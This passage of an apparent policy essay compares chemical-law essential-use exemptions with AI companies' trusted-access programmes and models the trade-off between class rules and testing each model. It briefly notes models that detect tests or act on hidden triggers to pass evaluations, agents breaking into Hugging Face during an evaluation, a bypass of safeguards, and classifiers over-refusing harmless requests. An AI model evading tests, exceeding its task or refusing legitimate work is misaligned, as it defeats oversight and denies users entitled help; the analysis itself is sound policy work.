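A week later the company released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic says both versions use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests that involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or that appear meant to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

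Since October security workers have been able to apply for three levels of access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming suspected flaws | Identity, description of the work, account security |
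| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Evidence of a real testing team, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Joint review with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity, intended use, account security |
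| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced test attacks and vulnerability research | The same, plus separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

The tiers can differ widely in the capabilities they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, completed 95%.

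OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. A purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access.

Both companies also run programmes for biologists. Anthropic set up its programme with the US government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls. Its models still refuse to help anyone make weapons.

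### How trusted access differs from a legal exemption

Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners resembles the first half of the essential-use test, since it depends on how much harm society would suffer without the work. But governments had to approve the exemptions for CFC inhalers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves who can use the models they sell. Anthropic can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

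The US government overruled the seller once, on 12 June 2026, when it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations on 26 June and had lifted the controls by 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order was a poor substitute for an essential-use test because it cut off foreign hospitals as well as foreign criminals. Anthropic now wants lawmakers to set the rules for such decisions in "strong regulation".

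Neither company's published rules require applicants to show that a weaker model or a human expert couldn't do the job. Anthropic comes closest by requiring applicants for its top tier to list what they can't do in the tier below. But this requirement only compares two levels of access to the same models and doesn't cover other tools.

The published rules also set no end date for an approval. OpenAI will remove one restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API in February 2027, but it advises customers to move to the most capable cyber model they can get. Under the Montreal Protocol, the approved tonnage shrank as alternatives arrived, whereas trusted access has grown from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber abilities.

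Essential-use exemptions and trusted access differ in purpose as well as strictness. An essential-use exemption is part of a phase-out. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026), an essay about oil, gas and coal, describes temporary exemptions as a "pressure-relief valve" for the last stage before a ban. Trusted access is more like the first stage of a release. Anthropic gave the ability to defenders first so that they could fix flaws before rivals released similar models, which it expected within six to 12 months. Setting an end date for defenders' access would make little sense if attackers were about to get the same tools.

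### Proposals for exemptions in AI rules

Nobody seems to have proposed essential-use exemptions for AI under that name, but one law and several proposals contain parts of the idea. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, "except for medical or safety reasons", as *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) notes. These grounds resemble "health or safety" in chemical law, but the exception's wording doesn't require a search for alternatives or set an end date.

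The Act is stricter about live face recognition in public places, which the police may use only where strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as finding a kidnapped person. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance, with limits on time, place and the people sought. This is the closest AI law comes to an essential-use exemption, but it regulates a particular use of a system, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

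For hacking abilities, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk abilities to all defenders, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the riskiest by default to everyone except a few. They would choose defenders by how much society depends on them and how securely they can use the tool. In one scheme, a government or developer keeps the most capable system to itself and uses it to run test attacks for other organisations, so a hospital, for example, would get the results without having access to the system.

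In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) consider models that a company uses only internally. After reviewing the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, they propose tiers of staff access "based on necessity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, would ban work towards superintelligence but could permit some classes of AI that are far from it, under international supervision and only in member countries. These exemptions would be based on the AI's distance from superintelligence rather than on need.

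### Three uses put to the test

A law could withhold strong hacking and biological capabilities from the public and let a regulator exempt essential uses under the two-part test used in chemical law. Under that test, an acceptable alternative could be a less capable or narrower model that does the job adequately and is harder to misuse.

#### Finding flaws in hospital software

The need is plain. Criminals regularly attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, and patients can die when systems fail.

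A public model would be enough for much of the work, though. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public version of Anthropic's model may now look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. The stronger access still matters for proving that a flaw is dangerous and for scanning compiled programs, whose original code the tester doesn't have. Hospitals buy most of their software, so they often have only the compiled version.

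Weaker models can also find many of the same flaws. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify every flaw that Fable 5 had found. But Anthropic was defending Fable 5's safeguards, so it had an interest in that result, and the flaws were fairly easy to find. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results on a harder test, in which models rediscover known flaws. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. If those scores carried over to a product with 100 flaws, the stronger model would find about eight more, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

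But Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now confirming, reporting and fixing flaws, and many hospitals have few people to do this. The exemption would therefore be more useful to a company that makes infusion pumps or records systems, because it can fix a flaw once for all its customers. A regulator could require named testers, testing on copies of the software that are not connected to patients, and a deadline for reporting flaws. The exemption might last a year and be renewed only if public models still missed serious flaws.

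#### Designing a protein for a vaccine

Many vaccines train the immune system on a protein from a virus, and designers may alter the protein to keep it in the right shape. A vaccine against a virus such as Nipah, which kills 40% to 75% of people known to be infected, would easily count as necessary for health.

It is harder to say whether the work needs the strongest model. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders, which are proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, for 12 targets, including a Nipah protein. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic says is typical. But binders are a starting point for drugs rather than vaccines, so this is only indirect evidence. In an earlier competition, a design that attached to another part of the same Nipah protein bound about as tightly as Mythos 5.1's best.

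The best comparison with a weaker model is a 24-hour test of binder design, in which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. That 2.5-point gap would hardly justify an exemption for Mythos 5.2. But Opus 5.5 ran with its safeguards off, so using it instead might also require an exemption.

Specialised protein software is a narrower alternative, and Mythos 5.1 itself used open-source tools of this kind. This software can't break into a network, but a skilled person has to run it, and it doesn't always match the general models. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised ones at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

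In an outbreak, the speed of a more capable model might justify an exemption. Anthropic says its protein experts did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5, although it doesn't compare this with their speed using an Opus model. A regulator could reasonably refuse Mythos for routine vaccine work, allow a less capable model under supervision, and keep an emergency procedure ready. An approval could name the virus and the laboratory, require the model's hacking safeguards to stay on, and expire when the project ends.

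#### A general coding assistant

Society's dependence on software does not make every coding assistant essential. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. That large economic benefit does not count under the essential-use test.

Alternatives are also easy to find. On one coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Fable is an alternative to Mythos because it does ordinary programming but blocks most offensive hacking. A coding assistant therefore does not need an exemption from a rule that restricts only hacking requests.

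The answer changes if the rule restricts models instead of requests. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its strong coding and reasoning, so a ban on every model able to hack well would also remove the best coding assistants. Their users would need exemptions, and a regulator applying the essential-use test honestly would have to refuse most applications. That would be a serious drawback, and it is a good reason for a class rule to restrict access to an ability rather than the models that have it.

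| Use | Is it necessary? | Would a weaker or narrower model do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in hospital software | Yes | Usually for finding flaws, less often for compiled programs and exploits | One-year exemption for software makers and specialist testers |
| Protein design for a vaccine | Yes | Probably for routine work, unclear in an outbreak | Supervised access to a weaker model, with an emergency procedure |
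| General coding assistant | Mostly no | Yes | No exemption |

### Exempting the user

A surgical gown and a tin of ski wax are separate products, so an inspector can tell which may contain PFAS. But Fable and Mythos are the same weights, so an exemption for one use has to permit certain people, on certain accounts, to make certain requests.

A company can enforce the limits of an exemption while it runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic ties each approval to one organisation, whose administrators assign access to particular workspaces or roles. It also keeps most users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. This creates a privacy risk, since a record of a hospital's weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker, and Anthropic is developing a system in which customers store the data themselves. None of these controls would work on published weights.

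The classifiers also make mistakes. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Researchers objected when Fable 5 sent biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic later reported that its biology safeguards interrupted harmless basic questions 85% less often than at launch. Better classifiers reduce the number of people who need an exemption.

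### Copies and quotas

Governments could shrink the methyl bromide exemption through annual quotas because farmers can use each tonne only once. An AI model, by contrast, remains available after each use, and a thief who copies it can run it as often as their computing power allows.

A regulator could instead limit the number of users, as Anthropic does with its caps of 75 and 25 people, or limit computing time. Limiting users makes leaks less likely. Limiting computing time is less promising, because GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network needed so little of it. A quota too small for one such attack would also be too small for serious defensive work.

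Attackers may not need to steal the restricted model, because they can use open models just behind the frontier or, if they work for a government, build their own. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that withholding such abilities from all defenders creates an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use tools that defenders lack. It would therefore be sensible to give both the restriction and the exemption an expiry date, and to review them when comparable models become freely available.

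### Attackers who want the same thing

One of OpenAI's test requests was for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts Chrome's login cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, even with Daybreak Blue, but GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how to build it. A security tester and a thief could send the same request, so the decision whether to help depends mainly on who is asking and whether the computer's owner has agreed.

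Vetting can't fully prevent misuse. An employee of an approved company may be dishonest, or a criminal may take over an approved account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A restriction can still help if it makes attacks rarer or easier to trace. Requiring hardware security keys, as OpenAI has done for individual Daybreak users since September, makes accounts harder to steal.

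Vetting the user also does nothing to stop a model from going beyond its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks of misalignment as well as misuse, and recommends running them in isolated environments. A legal exemption could make this isolation compulsory.

### Who gains from gatekeeping

Trusted access gives sellers power over their competitors. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and runs on Mythos 5.2. Another company that wants to build a security service on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model directly. A rival that Anthropic turns down has no independent body to appeal to.

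The checks also somewhat favour established firms. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier with a recent public credit for finding a flaw, a recognised accreditation or a recognised membership. Otherwise, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work as a way to widen access. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, and the company aims to answer within two days. These measures help small defenders, but Anthropic still chooses which ones benefit.

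Outsiders can't easily judge the choices either. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy is defensible, since a list of everyone with a powerful hacking tool would show thieves where to look. But a regulator could see the names in confidence and publish the reasons for each type of approval. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of security work.

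### Exempting safety research

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities need access to models that have them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government evaluators so they could examine its hacking skills and safeguards. A capability limit without a research exemption would stop that work.

The EU's AI Act already has a broad exemption for research and testing. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the Act doesn't apply to models made solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before release, except tests in real-world conditions. The same exemption in a capability limit would excuse much of what AI companies do with their strongest models, because they use them internally before release. Testing can also cause harm. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,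 in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

A narrower exemption could apply Stix and colleagues' necessity tiers to each experiment. A researcher measuring how well a model breaks into networks needs its hacking safeguards turned off and a test network isolated from the internet. Those safeguards can usually stay on when researchers study whether the model lies to its users.

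## When a class rule does better than testing one by one

A class rule with exemptions will block some harmless AI models because officials can't foresee every good use, while testing each variant will let some dangerous models through because no test catches every danger. The choice depends on how often each mistake happens and how much damage it does.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, whose content a court or regulator works out case by case after someone has acted. The EU proposed a rule when it set a limit of 25 parts per billion for a single PFAS, and it used a standard when it demanded that AI image generators have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

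*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the law requires and a judge or official has to work it out again afterwards. A rule is therefore the better choice when many similar cases will come up. People are also more likely to obey the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

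Class rules correspond only loosely to Kaplow's rules, and case-by-case testing only loosely to his standards. A fixed test with a fixed pass mark is a rule, even if it has to be applied to each model. An essential-use exemption works as a standard, because nobody knows exactly what counts as "critical for the functioning of society" until officials decide on an application. Under a class rule with exemptions, regulators therefore still work case by case, but they examine uses instead of hazards.

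Critics often complain that rules cover too much or too little. Kaplow attributes this to a law's simplicity, which is separate from when lawmakers settle its content. A class rule can be as detailed as its drafters want, as the 14 subclasses of flame retardant show, but a more detailed rule takes longer to write.

### Who has to provide the evidence

Usually nobody knows whether a new variant is dangerous, so the burden of proof determines whether it can be sold. An untested variant stays on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, whereas a rule that requires the maker to earn an exemption keeps it off the market until the maker does so.

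In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating may never get it. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers often advise them not to write down dangers that could come up in court. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report on risks. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

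This supports some class rules much more than others. A crude definition is enough for a rule that only requires developers to register every model above a compute threshold, because a harmless developer caught by mistake loses only a little time. A ban on releasing a whole class is a substantive rule, and Casper and colleagues would want a careful cost-benefit analysis first, along with criteria that the government can adapt.

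### A small model of the losses

A simple calculation shows what such an analysis has to weigh. It gives the average loss per variant under each design:

testing: c + p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fB

class rule with exemptions: a + phH + (1 − p)(1 − g)B

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a variant is hazardous | 0.05 |
| H | Harm if a hazardous variant gets through | 1,000 |
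| B | Benefit of a harmless variant | 20 |
| s | Share of hazardous variants that the test catches | To be found |
| f | Share of harmless variants that the test wrongly stops | 0.05 |
| g | Share of harmless variants that get an exemption | 0.3 |
| h | Share of hazardous variants that get an exemption | 0.02 |
| c and a | Cost of deciding on one variant, by testing (c) or under the class rule (a) | Equal |

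In each formula, the middle term is the harm from hazardous variants that get through, and the last term is the benefit lost when the design blocks harmless ones. With these values, and leaving out the equal costs of deciding, the class rule loses:

0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.7 × 20 = 1 + 13.3 = 14.3

Testing loses 50(1 − s) + 0.95, where s is the share of hazardous variants the test catches. The class rule loses less only if s is below about 0.73.

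The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured s for tests of frontier models, because that would require a complete list of dangerous models to check the test against. The useful part is how the break-even point moves when one value changes:

| Change to the example | The class rule does better if the test catches fewer than |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Harm of 10,000 instead of 1,000 | 96% |
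| Harm of 250 | It never does better |
| 2% of variants are hazardous instead of 5% | 34% |
| 10% of variants are hazardous | 86% |
| 60% of harmless variants get an exemption instead of 30% | 85% |
| 20% of hazardous variants get through the class rule instead of 2% | 55% |

The last row describes a realistic worry. A hazardous variant that falls outside the definition does as much harm as one that gets an exemption. Drug makers, for example, found nitazenes and orphines outside the classes governments had defined.

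The chance that a variant is hazardous also varies widely. Compression rarely removes an ability, so for a compressed copy of a model already known to be dangerous, p might be 0.9. The class rule then does better unless the test catches about 98% of hazards. For a routine update of a model that passed its tests, p might be below 1%, and the class rule would never do better in this example. But small updates occasionally matter a lot. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that new models are usually incremental improvements, but that now and then one "crosses an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". Willison's example is the pair of models that made coding agents reliable enough for daily use in November 2025.

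#### More variants

Kaplow's point about costs applies to c and a. Suppose that writing the class rule costs 1,000 units once and each exemption decision costs 1, while testing costs 5 per variant. With 50 variants, the class rule costs 21 per variant and does better than testing only if the test catches fewer than about 41% of hazards. With 500 variants, the class rule costs 3 per variant, and that threshold rises to about 77%.

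A large number of variants also strains the testers. In the example, testing easily does better than the class rule if a test catches 90% of hazards and every variant is tested. But if the testers can't keep up and more than about a fifth of the variants go on sale untested, the class rule does better.

In the EU, providers run most of the tests, and the Commission's AI Office checks their work. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began in August 2026 (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

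#### Shared blind spots

An obvious way to improve weak testing is to add a second tester. If a company's test catches 60% of hazards, and an outside test also catches 60% but misses different ones, together they catch:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

That is enough for testing to do better than the class rule in the example if the second test is cheap, even if it doubles the false alarms. But if both testers use similar tasks and miss the same hazards, they still catch only 60%, and the class rule does better.

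Different tests of AI models probably miss many of the same hazards. A model that can detect tests may behave well in all of them, and one that misbehaves only when its input contains a hidden marker will pass any test without that marker. A test that misses a hazard in one model is also likely to miss it in that model's descendants, so a hundred clean results from one family of models may provide little more information than the first.

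### A presumption that makers can rebut

Lawmakers can also combine the two designs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, but lets the provider argue that the model poses no such risk. The European Commission's page *Article 52*, which has the current text of that part of the Act, sets out the procedure. The provider must send its arguments with its two-week notification and show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that aren't well enough substantiated.

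A provider can't delay the extra duties by contesting the presumption. According to the European Commission's FAQ, if the provider's arguments fail, the duties have applied since its model met the threshold, and if they succeed, the duties end only when it learns of the decision. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider may submit benchmark scores and technical details, but can't argue that its safeguards make the model acceptable. In the terms used to regulate chemicals, the presumption is about the model's hazard, and safeguards affect only its risk.

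Below the threshold, the burden moves to the Commission, which has to designate models one by one. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The test for rebutting the presumption is weak because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. A provider could succeed by showing that its competitors now have more advanced models, even if its own is as dangerous as before. The presumption adds duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, but doesn't keep a model off the market. If it did, companies would try much harder to rebut it.

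Suppose rebuttals in the example raise the share of harmless variants that get through from 30% to 60%, and the share of hazardous ones from 2% to 5%. The average loss falls from 14.3 to 10.1, and the class rule now does better unless the test catches at least 82% of hazards. But that result holds only if rebuttals rarely succeed for dangerous models. If makers can rebut the presumption just by passing the ordinary test, every hazard the test misses still gets through, and the presumption changes little except for untested models. A regulator could avoid this by also requiring an explanation of why the hazard should be absent, as ECHA does for read-across. For most AI abilities, nobody can yet give such an explanation, so few rebuttals would succeed at first.

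### Covering variants until someone tests them

A lighter hybrid keeps case-by-case testing but holds back each variant until its test is done. Releasing an untested variant costs pH on average, and holding it back costs (1 − p)B. In the example these are 50 and 19. Holding it back is better whenever:

p > B ÷ (B + H) = 20 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 0.02

So a regulator should hold back an untested variant if more than about one variant in fifty is hazardous. The delay is temporary, and users have the previous model in the meantime, so the true loss from holding a variant back is probably less than 19. The regulator could apply the rule automatically to copies of a model with a known hazard and let minor updates of a well-tested model go ahead. It has to act before release, because nobody can hold back published weights.

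In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly propose using compute as a first filter and then evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs. A government could require precautions based on compute alone, but it should be possible to remove them later if they prove unnecessary. They also note that post-training improvements can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A variant may therefore need a new test even if it used hardly any more compute than the previous version.

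### Limits only for the worst harms

Lawmakers could also apply class limits only to hazards above a certain severity and leave the rest to testing. If a test catches 60% of hazards and the other values are unchanged, a class rule does better once the harm exceeds 650. If the test catches 90%, the harm has to exceed about 3,100. The severity threshold should therefore rise as tests improve.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 could serve as the threshold for harm. It is harder to decide in advance which abilities could cause that much harm. A law would probably have to name fields such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, and someone would have to keep the list up to date.

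Limiting dangerous requests instead of whole models changes the result more than any severity line does. Suppose harmless users keep 95% of their benefit, because the limit affects few of their requests, while a fifth of the hazard gets past the safeguards. The class rule then does better if the test catches less than 80% of hazards, even though the rule stops far fewer hazardous uses than in the original example. Anthropic does roughly this when it sends some requests to a weaker model. The approach works only while a company controls the computers that run the model.

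### Lawmaking and release dates

Developers now release frontier models much faster than any legislature can pass laws. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September. That is one every 19 days on average, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. China's ten main developers released at least 28 more in the same period of 2026.

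The AI industry moves at an uneven pace. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down, and mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Sam Altman attributed this partly to everyone being back from their summer holidays.

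Customers switch almost as quickly. The web hosting company Vercel put a model's half-life at six weeks and found that most AI traffic went to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who may switch sooner than other people.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Two weeks' notice to the EU after a model crosses the threshold | 14 days |
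| Average gap between flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI, to 22 September 2026 | 19 days |
| Gaps between Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | 57 and 60 days |
| Wait before a provider can ask the EU to reassess a designated model | 6 months |
| From the EU's investigation of Grok to its ban on sexual deepfakes | 10 to 11 months |
| Average EU restriction of a single PFAS | 5 years |

Many tests take days or weeks, so they fit into these gaps, but the regulator's follow-up may take too long. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But it relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations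 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. If use of a model really halves every six weeks, only about 5% of that use remains after six months. An investigation that took that long would concern a model that customers had mostly abandoned, although people could still be running copies if its weights were public.

At the rate in the Chinese count, those 12 companies release about 58 flagship models a year. If the AI Office's 36 evaluation staff did nothing but examine these models, each would get about seven months of one person's time, which is enough for a serious look. The case that the staff could examine every model this way is much weaker once Google, Meta and xAI are included, along with all the smaller versions and updates.

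A well-defined class rule covers new models without needing amendment. The EU began investigating Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, in January 2026 after sexual deepfakes appeared there, and the ban on systems that make them took effect on 2 December (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). At one every 19 days, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about 17 flagship models in that time, but the ban applies whichever model an app uses. A compute threshold goes out of date faster, and by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 figure (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

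Variants released while a class rule is being written can still cause losses. In the example, the average loss per variant is 50 with neither a test nor a class rule, about 21 with a test that catches 60% of hazards, and 14.3 with the class rule. If variants arrive steadily and testing could start at once, the class rule does better overall only if fewer than about 19% of them come out before it takes effect. A rule that took 11 months to write would therefore have to stay useful until almost five years after the work began. One that took five years would have to last until about year 27, which is plausible for a class of molecules but hard to imagine for a definition of dangerous AI.

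Most of that loss disappears if testing continues while lawmakers write the class rule, because each variant then loses 21 in the meantime instead of 50. The EU has only partly done this with PFAS. It has kept controlling some of them by other routes, but nobody has started a new restriction procedure since the class proposal in 2023.
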